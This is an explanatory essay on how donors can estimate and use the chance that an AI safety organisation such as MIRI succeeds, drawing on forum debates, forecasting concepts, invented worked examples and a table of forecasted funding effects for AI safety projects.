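# Estimating a safety organisation's chance of success, and using the estimate to decide what to fund

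## What a donor is asking when asking for the odds

Some charities work to prevent catastrophes that have never happened, such as human extinction caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Their donors tend to ask for the probability that the organisation will do what it set out to do, because they know the project may well fail and they have little to count. A donor to a malaria charity, by contrast, can ask how many bed nets it handed out last year.

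Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a "medium probability" of success. On LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, Peter Hurford (2013) asked, "What is this probability estimate based on and how is success defined?" (*How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*).

MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it moved in 2013 from public outreach to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would remain good for people even after it became far more capable than them. Yudkowsky replied to Hurford that the estimate rested mostly on neglect, because as far as he could see, nobody else was doing similar work.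 Success meant, first of all, building a Friendly AI.

Hurford had money to donate and several options for where to give it. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, explained in Hurford's thread that donors in the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, were weighing MIRI against other options. They could give to the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, or to a fund that would invest the money until a better opportunity came along.

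Hurford, who now publishes as Peter Wildeford, set out his own position in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* (Wildeford, 2013). He agreed that the far future matters most and that people can influence it, but he doubted that anyone could do so reliably. He planned to go back to giving to GiveWell's top charities, except where a gift would teach him something about impact.

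Some of the confusion came from the word "medium". Hurford asked about it again in a public question session that MIRI (2016) held on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nate Soares, by then the executive director, traced the phrase to older arguments about whether anybody should act on chances as small as those of winning a lottery. Compared with those, 1% or 10% is medium. A donor who took "medium" to mean about 50% would therefore have overestimated a 10% chance by a factor of five, or a 1% chance by a factor of fifty. Soares was comfortable putting MIRI's own odds above 1%, and he guessed that humanity had a fairly low chance of success, with wide error bars. A donor needs to keep these two probabilities separate because they refer to different events.

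### Four quantities

"The odds" can mean the probability that a catastrophe happens, the probability that the combined efforts to prevent it succeed, the probability that one organisation succeeds, or the change that one donation makes. These can differ widely, as some invented round numbers show.

Suppose the century could go 1,000 ways, and 400 of them would end in catastrophe if nobody worked on AI safety. The field's current work prevents catastrophe in 100 of those 400. In 5 of those 100, catastrophe would still have happened without one particular organisation, and "success" here means that the organisation makes that difference. Its programme needs $1 million, and a donor gives $10,000, or 1% of the total. If every dollar contributes equally, the donation accounts for 1% of those 5 futures, or one future in 20,000.

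| Quantity | Chance |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if nobody works to prevent it | 40% |
| The whole field averts it | 10% |
| The organisation makes the decisive difference | 0.5% |
| The $10,000 donation makes the decisive difference | 0.005% |

The top figure is 8,000 times the bottom one. A donor can be very frightened of AI, with good reason, and still reduce the risk very little with a gift. The last row is the donation's marginal effect, which is how much it changes the probability of an outcome compared with not giving. The calculation treats every dollar as equally effective only for simplicity. A real gift might pay for a researcher whom nobody else would have hired, or it might replace money that another donor was about to give.

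Shulman described MIRI's position in much this way, without the figures. He thought that work on AI risk as a whole, over time, had a small-to-medium probability of making an enormous difference. MIRI's part had to be far smaller, because it was a tiny organisation beside the AI field and the world's governments, advanced AI might be too distant for its work to matter, its approach might prove irrelevant, and others might do the same work later anyway. He wrote in Hurford's thread that he still believed MIRI's existence had lowered the risk, though by less than a 10% probability, and that this made it worthwhile. He compared it to malaria vaccine research, where most laboratories will never invent a vaccine but are still worth having.

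Other people in the thread switched from one quantity to another. The commenter Rain gave MIRI about a 10% chance. Another commenter, gjm, followed Rain's link and found a forecast about whether humanity would still be around in roughly a hundred years, which is a different event from MIRI succeeding. Humanity might survive because nobody could build superhuman AI, in which case MIRI would have achieved nothing. Or MIRI might stop a dangerous AI, and something else might then kill everyone.

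Rain answered that AI was bad by default and that nobody else seemed to be working on the problem. If both beliefs are true, the substitution is nearly harmless, because when only MIRI can make the outcome good, the chance of a good outcome almost equals the chance that MIRI succeeds. Yudkowsky's appeal to neglect relies on the same reasoning. The two chances differ if either belief is false, because other groups may solve the problem, or it may be easier than MIRI supposed.

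Hurford distrusted a related argument, that MIRI will dramatically affect the future because superintelligence will almost certainly transform it, people can change how that goes by working on it, and MIRI is one of the only groups doing so. He accepted the premises for the sake of argument but rejected the conclusion, because it assumes either that any work in the area steers the outcome or that MIRI's work does. A commenter called Nornagest thought "almost certainly" was too strong and suggested 80% or 90%, adding that the change would weaken the argument only a little. That seems right, and it supports Hurford's objection, because the uncertainty that matters to a donor lies in the step from the premises to the conclusion. Rain replied that the 10% already allowed for such doubts.

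Conditional estimates also cause confusion. In the invented numbers, the field averts catastrophe in 10% of all futures, but in 25% of the futures where there is a catastrophe to avert. One participant asked the commenter Furcas how likely MIRI was to have been valuable if the far future turned out well. Furcas said more than 10%, maybe 50%, but also believed that humanity would almost certainly fail. These views are compatible. If a good future has a 2% chance, and MIRI is responsible for half of the good futures, then MIRI's unconditional chance is 1%. Quoting only the 50% would badly mislead a donor. Shulman disagreed with both judgements, since he thought doom less likely and MIRI's share of any rescue smaller.

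Even the word "valuable" needed defining. The commenter Kawoomba took Shulman to be saying that MIRI would probably turn out worthless, and asked why he worked there. But Kawoomba would call MIRI valuable if it merely got prominent people to take up the problem a couple of years sooner, whereas Shulman had been asking whether a catastrophe would have happened without MIRI, which is a much harder test to pass.

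A probability of success therefore applies to a stated goal and date. MIRI's goals have changed since Hurford asked. By the time of its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) was pressing for political measures that it called "a big deal". The chance of winning those measures needs a separate estimate from the chance of building a Friendly AI.

### Expected impact

A tiny chance can still be worth paying for if the stakes are large. Expected impact is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Two of Wildeford's examples, each with a ticket that costs $2, make a short demonstration:

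- A coin flip for $100: 0.5 × $100 − $2 = $48
- A one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion: 0.000001 × $1,000,000,000 − $2 = $998

By this measure, the ticket that nearly always loses is about twenty times better value. Long shots in philanthropy work the same way. The project will probably fail, and the case for funding it depends on how much success would matter.

The method requires a probability. Wildeford then imagined a $2 ticket for a $100 prize, where the player knows only that the chance of winning is somewhere around 1 in 150 to 1 in 10. At 1 in 10, the ticket gains $8 on average, and at 1 in 150 it loses $1.33. It breaks even at 1 in 50, but the player cannot tell whether the real odds are better or worse than that. He felt that giving to speculative causes was this kind of bet.

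His reluctance is understandable, but the lottery example does not quite justify it. A player who thought every chance in that range equally likely would put the average at just over 5%, and at 5% the ticket is a good buy. The player would have to doubt the range itself to refuse the ticket, and Wildeford had reason for such doubt. One published estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41, but GiveWell found five errors in the underlying spreadsheets, and the corrected figure was $326.43. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 100 for a treatment that people had studied, he saw no reason to trust anyone's ranges for AI.

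The sum must also include outcomes in which a project does harm. Wei Dai, another participant in Hurford's thread, argued that research on Friendly AI could bring advanced AI closer and, in its later stages, might directly produce a dangerous system. Suppose the organisation in the example averts a catastrophe in 5 futures out of 1,000 and causes one in 2 others. Its net effect falls from 5 to 3, and the value of the $10,000 falls in proportion. If it causes a catastrophe in 5 futures, the donation has no net value. For this reason, Dai said, a willingness to multiply small probabilities does not by itself justify the donation. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could reasonably expect the work to do more harm than good.

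### What makes an estimate informative

If an organisation does supply a number, some standard forecasting terms can describe where it might have come from and how good it is.

A base rate is how often comparable projects have succeeded. If 4 of 50 earlier projects of similar ambition reached their goals, the base rate is 8%, and a forecaster can start there and adjust for how the new project differs. It is hard to decide which projects are comparable. Shulman looked to the record of start-up companies and their founders, while Dai thought of philosophers who believe they have solved a philosophical problem, almost all of whom turn out to be wrong or at least incomplete. These comparisons give very different starting points for the same organisation.

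Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that do not.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell which grants are more likely to succeed. Suppose a funder is considering 100 grants, of which 20 will succeed. One adviser gives every grant a 20% chance. This adviser is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between grants. A second adviser gives 20 grants a 60% chance each and the other 80 a 10% chance each. Twelve of the favoured 20 succeed, as do 8 of the rest. This adviser is also calibrated, and a funder who backed only the favoured 20 would triple the success rate, from 20% to 60%.

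No one can check either property from one forecast about one organisation. If MIRI had announced a 10% chance of success and then failed, that failure would have been likely under its forecast and slightly more likely under a forecast of 1%.

### Two answers

People at MIRI disagreed about whether donors need an estimate of its chance of success. Shulman thought they do, because MIRI was asking for money and time that have other uses. Yudkowsky thought donors can judge which plan is more likely to lead to an acceptable outcome without assigning an absolute probability to any plan.

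## Deciding what would count as success

A donor who wants a number has to know what event it is the probability of. A forecast needs an event that either happens or doesn't, a deadline, and a person or data source that will settle whether it happened. "Making AI go well" has none of these. People haven't agreed on how much harm AI can do before it counts as having gone badly. There is no deadline, and AI could go well for twenty years and then go badly. The people who know most about AI already disagree over how it is going, so it isn't clear who would judge.

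Old predictions show how much this matters. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from the record of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. One 1964 forecast was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It gives dates, but nobody can score it without first deciding how accurate a "reliable" forecast must be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned needed some guesswork to score a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000. It was worded just as precisely, but neither of their sources had figures for 2000. He noted that a forecaster can make almost any vague forecast precise by appointing a person to rule on it, though the cost is often too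 high.

Yudkowsky and Shulman tried to find a test of this kind in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, the 2013 thread that Hurford started. Yudkowsky asked Shulman to name the first thing he thought Yudkowsky couldn't achieve. Shulman proposed a jury of AI researchers, who would compare the output of MIRI's workshops with work by people with similar credentials, as far as possible without knowing who had produced which. Yudkowsky thought academics would be terrible judges of anything that lacked overwhelming evidence, and he did not particularly expect MIRI to satisfy them before the end of the world. Shulman also offered to pick a target from MIRI's plans for the next one, three or five years, if Yudkowsky would list them. They never agreed on an event or a judge.

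### Yudkowsky's two definitions

Yudkowsky's first definition of success was a Friendly AI, because he thought that people who see their job as lecturing others about the problem, rather than solving it themselves, are very unlikely to confront its hardest parts. Aiming to solve the problem may be good advice for researchers. As a forecasting target, the definition at least specifies an event, but it gives no date, and somebody would still have to decide whether the AI was friendly.

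His second definition was much looser. He would not feel that MIRI had let down its donors if others reused its work after it closed, or if "the true history as written in the further future says that MIRI mattered".

These two definitions could have very different probabilities. Suppose that in 2 of 1,000 possible futures, MIRI builds a Friendly AI. In another 48, somebody else builds one with the help of MIRI's research. In another 250, nobody uses the research, but historians credit MIRI with getting people to worry about AI a few years sooner. The chance of success is then 0.2% under the first definition and 30% under the second, which is 150 times as high for the same work.

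The second definition also requires someone to be alive to write the history. Since an organisation can matter by making things worse, a donor would want to add "for the better" to it.

Even with that addition, credit is hard to assign. In Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), Scott Alexander considered whether MIRI deserved any credit for Google's agreement to set up an AI ethics board. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who were expected to hold Google to the board's recommendations, were MIRI's largest and third-largest donors. But Alexander admitted that they and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg might have pushed for the same board even if none of them had ever heard of MIRI, and he had no way to tell. Future historians will have more documents, but they won't be able to observe what would have happened without MIRI either.

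The first definition has this problem too. If MIRI built a Friendly AI a month before another group would have, it would have succeeded by Yudkowsky's standard while changing very little.

### Progress and success

Much of the disagreement in the 2013 thread was about whether funding mathematicians would achieve anything. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would doubt that workshops and researchers would produce progress if this were an ordinary maths problem and the world didn't depend on it. He suspected that people were inferring the problem's difficulty from its importance. He wrote that it is hard to add much when many people are already working on a problem, but that hardly anyone was working on this one.

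Furcas replied that he doubted success, not progress. He argued that Friendly AI researchers had one chance to get it right, and were racing people with the easier task of building an AI that need not be friendly. Getting 80% of the way to a solution would not help if everyone died first. Another commenter, roystgnr, thought MIRI's isolation was excellent evidence that nobody would duplicate its work, but no evidence either way on whether anybody would solve the problem. One reply mentioned encryption, which the world's economy came to depend on before anyone had proved it secure.

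Yudkowsky can be right that funding speeds up the work even if Furcas is right that the work will probably fail. Suppose that researchers will take 40 years to find a safe method without a donor's money and 35 years with it. The money makes the difference only if someone first builds a dangerous AI between years 35 and 40, because before then even the funded researchers would be too late, and after then they would have finished in time anyway. Say there is a 5% chance that the dangerous AI arrives in that period and a 10% chance that it arrives later. The money then raises the chance of success from 10% to 15%, so the work will still probably fail.

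Furcas wrote that progress matters only as far as it makes success more likely, which seems correct. He also treated the low chance of success as a reason not to give, but that doesn't follow, because the donor in the example is paying for the rise of five percentage points in that chance.

Progress can also turn out to be unnecessary. Shulman argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, a few hundred AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times faster, should do so in less than a month. Early human work would then matter much less. Wei Dai doubted the argument because he expected such AIs to be better at making AI more capable than at answering the philosophical questions he thought safety depended on.

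MIRI's later history illustrates the difference between progress and success. In MIRI's 2016 question session, Soares recalled saying a year earlier that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of five open problems within five years. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had since developed logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Soares counted this as serious progress on two of the five problems, maybe three. So by its own assessment, MIRI had met its target about four years early. But by the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that a separate research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", and in January 2024 MIRI judged it very unlikely that the field as a whole would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

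One commenter on the 2024 announcement thought this was too gloomy. Newton, Darwin and Einstein each made advances that looked sudden to outsiders, and the commenter thought researchers might still solve the technical problem within ten years. If scientific progress comes in such jumps, a run of missed targets is only weak evidence that the final goal is out of reach.

### Outcomes, use by others and milestones

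An organisation can state the probability that the final outcome will happen, that other people will use its work, or that it will reach a milestone, meaning an intermediate result that can be checked. Targets that are easier to judge usually provide less evidence of impact.

| Target | Example | How easily someone can judge it | What it reveals about impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | A treaty that the organisation brought about prevents a catastrophe | With great difficulty, since nobody can observe the world without the treaty | Nearly everything |
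| Use by others | A government adopts wording from the organisation's draft treaty | Fairly easily if the use is public, less so if it happens in private | Something, depending on what the government would have done anyway |
| Milestone | The organisation publishes the draft by a stated date | Very easily | Little on its own |

MIRI's current aims range from one end of this table to the other. Its 2024 policy objective was to increase the probability that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. An agreement would be an event, so a forecaster could add a date and estimate its probability. But nobody can observe an increase in that probability. MIRI could meet its objective even if no treaty followed, or governments could sign a treaty that MIRI had done nothing to bring about.

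MIRI's December fundraising appeal (MIRI 2025) includes a real example of each step. Yudkowsky and Soares had written a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, as anyone can check. Several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. That is a kind of use, though outsiders have only MIRI's word for it, and the members may have been being polite. MIRI acknowledged that it remained to be seen whether any of this would lead to action, and said that media coverage was not its end goal.

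A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the appeal, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, asked MIRI which of its projects had been major successes, and how it could tell that they had met their goals and that the goals were valuable. A sales figure can show whether a project met its goal, but not whether the goal was valuable.

Outsiders can help judge research too, but they won't always agree. In 2016, MIRI staff member Rob Bensinger was asked how a layman could evaluate the organisation. He separated whether it was working on the right problems from whether it was making reasonable progress on them, and gave mixed evidence on both. For instance, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought logical induction was important, while Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by a set of preliminary results that led to it. Even with a milestone such as "serious progress", someone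 still has to judge whether it has been met.

### From a milestone to an outcome

A donor can connect a milestone to an outcome by multiplying probabilities, as long as each one assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose an organisation plans to release a tool that detects when an AI system is deceiving its users. The figures are invented:

- The organisation releases the tool by the end of next year: 80%
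- A leading AI company uses it, given that the organisation releases it: 20%
- The tool prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, given that the company uses it: 5%

The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If the organisation published only the 80%, a donor who took it for the chance of preventing a catastrophe would overestimate that chance by a factor of 100, even though the figure was true and might be perfectly calibrated. The figure could also lead a donor to the wrong organisation. Suppose a second group has only a 30% chance of finishing its tool, but a company would be 50% likely to use the finished tool, and the tool, if used, would be 20% likely to prevent the catastrophe. The group's overall chance of preventing the catastrophe is 3%, nearly four times that of the first group. Donors who compared only the milestones would choose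 the first group, and organisations that knew this would have a reason to set themselves easy milestones.

Hitting the milestone also changes the estimate only slightly. Once the first group has released its tool, the chance that it prevents a catastrophe rises from 0.8% to 1%. If a company then uses the tool, the chance rises to 5%. A donor who wants to learn whether a project is working should therefore pay more attention to who uses it than to whether it shipped on time. Missing the milestone would change the estimate more than hitting it, because in this example the project would then have no chance of success.

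The 5% is the least certain number in the estimate, because no one can look up how often such tools have prevented a catastrophe. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0.16% to 2.4%. Making the 80% more accurate would hardly narrow that range.

A chain like this can also be too pessimistic, because it covers only one route to success. Yudkowsky warned in the 2013 thread that successes don't come through foreseen avenues. For example, the tool might fail, but one of its developers might go on to write an important safety law. If all the other routes together had a 0.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and none overlapped with the planned one, the total would rise from 0.8% to 1.3%. This is a reason to add an allowance for surprises, which the donor can question like any other number.

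### What people hear in a word like "medium"

If an organisation settles on an event, a date and a judge but describes its chances in words, readers may still estimate those chances very differently.

The best-known example comes from American intelligence. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the phrase without noticing that they disagreed about the chance of an attack.

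Kent and a colleague tried to fix this by assigning numbers to a few standard phrases:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned phrases like "serious possibility". The scheme never caught on. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought it gave language a bogus precision. He conceded to them that a writer can choose words carefully and still be misunderstood by readers who use them differently.

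Kent's poll of his board was informal, but his colleague David Wark found much the same problem in a survey. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, and much disagreement about other expressions. Muehlhauser listed several later studies of how widely people's readings of such words vary, but cautioned that he hadn't vetted them.

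"Medium" isn't in Kent's table. The phrase there closest to its ordinary meaning is probably "chances about even". But Soares counted 10% as medium, and Kent's phrase for that chance is "almost certainly not".

Participants in the 2013 thread had to work out for themselves what "medium probability" meant. Rain suspected that MIRI's leaders either now rated their chances below medium or meant less by the word than Hurford supposed. Shulman treated roughly 10% as the minimum, so the phrase could mean anything from there upwards. Another commenter, Yosarian2, avoided the word and put the chance that MIRI would directly have a big impact at about 5%, though nobody had defined "a big impact" either.

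MIRI has continued to use words where a donor might want numbers. In its 2024 announcement, it wrote that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", though every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. A reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 10% or 0.1%, a hundredfold difference.

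## From the odds of success to the effect of a donation

A donor who knew an organisation's exact chance of success still couldn't say what a gift to it would achieve. The organisation might be just as likely to succeed without the money, or its success might barely reduce the risk of catastrophe. The effect of a grant depends on both:

effect = [P(success with the grant) − P(success without it)] × reduction in catastrophe risk if the project succeeds

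Suppose a donor has $1 million and must choose between two projects. The figures are invented.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the grant | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of success with the grant | 5.5% | 60.2% |
| Increase | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Reduction in catastrophe risk if the project succeeds | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Effect of the grant | 5 in a million | 2 in a million |

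Project A is the better grant, although it will fail about 19 times in 20. B is far more likely to succeed, but most of that chance exists whether or not the donor gives. Low odds are no recommendation in themselves, though. If the grant raised A's chance only from 5% to 5.1%, its effect would be 1 in a million and B would be the better choice. (Some people doubt that a donor should act on effects this small at all, which is a separate dispute.)

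It can therefore make sense to fund a plan that will probably fail. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), a donor supported campaigns for a global ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, while saying that the plan probably wouldn't work. The donor thought every other plan was worse, but admitted having no strong argument for that view. Under the formula, such an argument would need to compare how much a donation raises each plan's chance of success and how much risk each plan would remove if it worked.

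Without the grant, a project may still get money from another funder. If there is a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for project A in full, the donor's million changes A's prospects only in the other 40% of cases, and its effect on A falls to 2 in a million. In the 60% of cases where the other funder would have paid, that funder now has a million dollars to spend on other projects, which may make up for some of the lost effect.

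### Forecasts with and without the money

In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, tried to estimate the bracketed part of the formula for real projects. The employee who announced the results disclosed the connection. The company collected 18 AI safety proposals that were still seeking money on 31 July. It then used its AI forecaster to estimate each project's chances if the donor gave nothing, a partial grant or the full amount.

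Funded projects can succeed more often than rejected ones because the donor picked stronger projects, so the simpler method of comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of a donation. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals are strong and 60 are weak. A grant raises a strong project's chance of success from 50% to 55%, and a weak one's from 10% to 15%. A donor with good judgement funds 18 strong projects and 2 weak ones. On average, 51% of the funded projects will succeed, against 21% of the others. The grants account for only 5 of the 30 percentage points between the two groups. The other 25 arise because the donor picked projects that were already more likely to succeed.

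A forecaster who hears that a donor has funded a project can make the same mistake, because the decision to give is evidence that the project looked promising. FutureSearch tried to avoid this by having its tool compare the same project at different funding levels.

It also needed an outcome that could apply to very different projects. The outcome it used was whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. This measures use by others, which is easier to judge than impact. For ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI development, the action was a parliamentarian signing one of its statements. For Transluce, which makes tools for evaluating AI models, it was a leading AI company or a government institute documenting its use of those tools.

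| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Partial / full grant | Chance with $0 | Partial | Full | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its statements | $250k / $1m | 39% | 54% | 70% | 31 |
| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $300k / $1.49m | 57% | 71% | 83% | 26 |
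| Apart Research | Two independent safety groups cite or build on its new research | $200k / $820k | 37% | 47% | 59% | 22 |
| Token taxes | A government document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $100k / $370k | 41% | 52% | 62% | 21 |
| Palisade Research | Two congressional hearings or US government publications cite its new findings | $250k / $1.13m | 40% | 48% | 59% | 19 |
| AI Digest | Government bodies, national media or policy processes cite it three times | $150k / $682k | 47% | 55% | 65% | 18 |
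| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build substantially on its new research | $100k / $400k | 38% | 45% | 55% | 17 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outsider uses, tests or cites its proof-of-training work | $250k / $2.47m | 11% | 16% | 27% | 16 |
| Foresight Institute AI Nodes | Independent safety groups adopt two results of its residencies | $125k / $503k | 16% | 21% | 29% | 13 |
| Standalone world-models (Thane Ruthenis) | A recognised safety group adopts newly published work from the project | $50k / $200k | 21% | 29% | 34% | 13 |
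| Understanding Trust (Abram Demski) | Two safety groups adopt his research on tiling agents | $50k / $144k | 22% | 28% | 33% | 11 |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $500k / $1.96m | 21% | 25% | 31% | 10 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of the camp's results | $20k / $50k | 16% | 20% | 26% | 10 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents justify action by pointing to its latest research | $500k / $2.9m | 12% | 15% | 21% | 9 |
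| AI Futures Project | Officials use its new materials in two government settings | $150k / $456k | 43% | 47% | 52% | 9 |
| PauseAI US | Ten sitting members of Congress sign its public letter | $100k / $450k | 7% | 10% | 15% | 8 |
| Timaeus | Two independent safety groups apply its methods or develop them further | $150k / $589k | 46% | 47% | 49% | 3 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism that it supported | $50k / $171k | 78% | 79% | 81% | 3 |

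The Tarbell Center is the project most likely to succeed, but the donation raises its chance of success only from 78% to 81%, one of the two smallest gains, because it will probably reach its target without the donor.

The projects asked for very different amounts, so a donor can't choose between them by their rank in the table alone. Tarbell asked for $171,000 for its 3 points and Evitable for $1.49 million for its 26, which is about $57,000 a point for both. AI Safety Camp, near the bottom of the table, would cost only $5,000 a point. The cost per point also depends on the size of the grant. The first $250,000 for ControlAI buys 15 points, and the remaining $750,000 buys 16 more.

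The gains also depend on how high FutureSearch set each target. Suppose a grant raises the average number of official citations from four to six, and citations arrive at random. The chance of getting at least two rises from 91% to 98%, a gain of about 7 points. The chance of getting at least six rises from 21% to 55%, a gain of 34 points, even though the grant adds the same two citations on average. Tarbell's gain might have been much larger with a harder target.

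The forecasts also don't cover the last part of the formula, the reduction in catastrophe risk. Nobody knows how much the risk falls when 250 parliamentarians sign a statement, or whether it falls more than when two companies use an evaluation tool. FutureSearch warned that its order was not a ranking of merit, since both the outcomes and the sums of money differed.

It also warned that nobody had contacted the applicants, although the forecaster ran an average of 78 searches and read 39 pages for each proposal. The forecaster's explanations could contain errors, and it paid less attention to red flags that would matter to a funder but hardly affect the chance of the chosen outcome. FutureSearch left out projects that the outcome didn't suit, such as Doom Debates, which tries to raise awareness.

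These gains will be hard to check even after 2028. Each project will receive only one amount of money, so nobody will see how it would have done with a different amount. Funders could test whether such estimates are right on average by choosing at random among similar proposals, but they would need many grants to detect a gain of 3 points.

### Why one organisation's share is so small

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Shulman gave reasons for thinking that MIRI mattered much less than AI safety as a whole. Each reason reduces some part of the formula, though he didn't put numbers on them. To see how large the reduction can be, suppose that all work on AI risk has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that one organisation does 2% of the work. If its work is as useful as everyone else's, its share of that chance is 0.2%.

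The organisation also has to do the work at a useful time. Shulman asked Yudkowsky to imagine it was 1960 and choose between two efforts. In the first, ten smart people would try to build a Friendly AI from 1960 to 1980. The second would start in 1990, with a billion dollars, a large supporting movement and teams working on several approaches. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both. But a donor with one sum of money has to choose, and the ten people in 1960 would have been working decades before anyone had the computers or methods to build such an AI. An even chance that the organisation's work comes too early to matter would halve its share to 0.1%.

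MIRI's approach may also be wrong. Its plan in 2013 was to build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, so its research had to help build AI as well as make it safe. Shulman said he would be surprised if the strange problems that MIRI studied turned out to be hugely useful for that. Yudkowsky replied that the size of the project wasn't the obstacle, since mainstream researchers were good at huge, straightforward projects. He expected them to make one of many possible fatal mistakes because they took far too little care. If he was right, a small, careful group could matter more than its output suggested. But it would still need to find a method that worked, and a one-in-five chance of that would reduce the share to 0.02%.

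Finally, somebody else might do the same work in time. Shulman thought that people such as Bill Gates and the AI researcher Peter Norvig knew about the risk but considered it too early to act, and would attend to it if advanced AI seemed close. A large part of the AI field might then solve in a few years what would take a small group decades. Kawoomba objected that some steps must be done in sequence, so whoever finished the job would probably save time by starting from MIRI's work. If there is an even chance that others would have done the organisation's work in time, the estimate halves to 0.01%.

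That is one chance in 10,000, a thousandth of the 10% for the whole field. A donor who pays for 1% of the organisation's budget would add about one chance in a million.

These discounts are easy to overdo. If the field succeeds, for instance, someone probably worked at the right time, so the 10% may already allow for some of the uncertainty about timing. An organisation can also be much more productive than its size suggests. Each factor should be relative to the average project in the field, so some factors could be greater than one for an unusually good organisation.

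Shulman also mentioned uncertainty about whether the work does good or harm. Unlike the other discounts, which can shrink a donation's effect towards zero, this one can make it negative.

### When the work might do harm

Wei Dai had warned in the 2013 thread that MIRI's research might hasten or even produce a dangerous AI, and he gave several reasons. He thought researchers would have to get most of the way to building an advanced AI before they could start on many of the safety problems, which would then take a long time to solve. Meanwhile, someone might steal or leak what they had learned. Just gathering 10 to 50 of the world's best researchers could spur competitors to move faster. And a team that overestimated its chance of success might also be overconfident about other things, including whether its AI was safe to switch on.

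Yudkowsky replied in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* that researchers should mostly keep secret any result that would speed up AI. He saw no plausible way for a planet to survive unless somebody did MIRI's job. He compared the worry to suspecting that GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, does more harm than good. He thought this was possible but not what anyone should expect, because good deeds that completely backfire are rare, which is why they make the news.

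Dai answered that Yudkowsky's confidence was not much evidence, because every researcher building advanced AI is just as unconvinced that their own work is harmful. Another participant suggested protecting the research with the kind of security that had mostly worked for the Manhattan Project. Dai thought that keeping secrets would take far more resources than stealing them. A team small enough to escape notice would have trouble attracting talent and fewer people to catch its mistakes.

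Neither of them put a number on the harm. Dai had shown that a donor has to include it in the estimate, but not that it outweighs the benefit. He agreed that MIRI was a force for good overall, and had supported it himself. He objected to research on decision theory and on reasoning under uncertainty in mathematics, which he thought would help people build AI sooner. He preferred work on ethics and consciousness, which as far as he could tell would not. MIRI later counted logical induction, a result about uncertainty in mathematics, as one of its main successes, though by Dai's reasoning it might also have brought dangerous AI closer.

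A small chance of harm can reverse the choice between projects A and B. Suppose the $1 million for A also creates a 0.4% chance that its research speeds up dangerous AI, which would raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm is 0.4% × 0.1 percentage points, or 4 in a million. A's net effect falls from 5 in a million to 1 in a million, so B is the better grant if it carries no such risk.

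If the chance of harm is above 0.5%, the grant to A makes a catastrophe more likely. If the harm would be ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.05%. A donor is unlikely to estimate such a small probability accurately, yet a small chance of harm can outweigh A's benefit, because that benefit also comes from a small change in probability.

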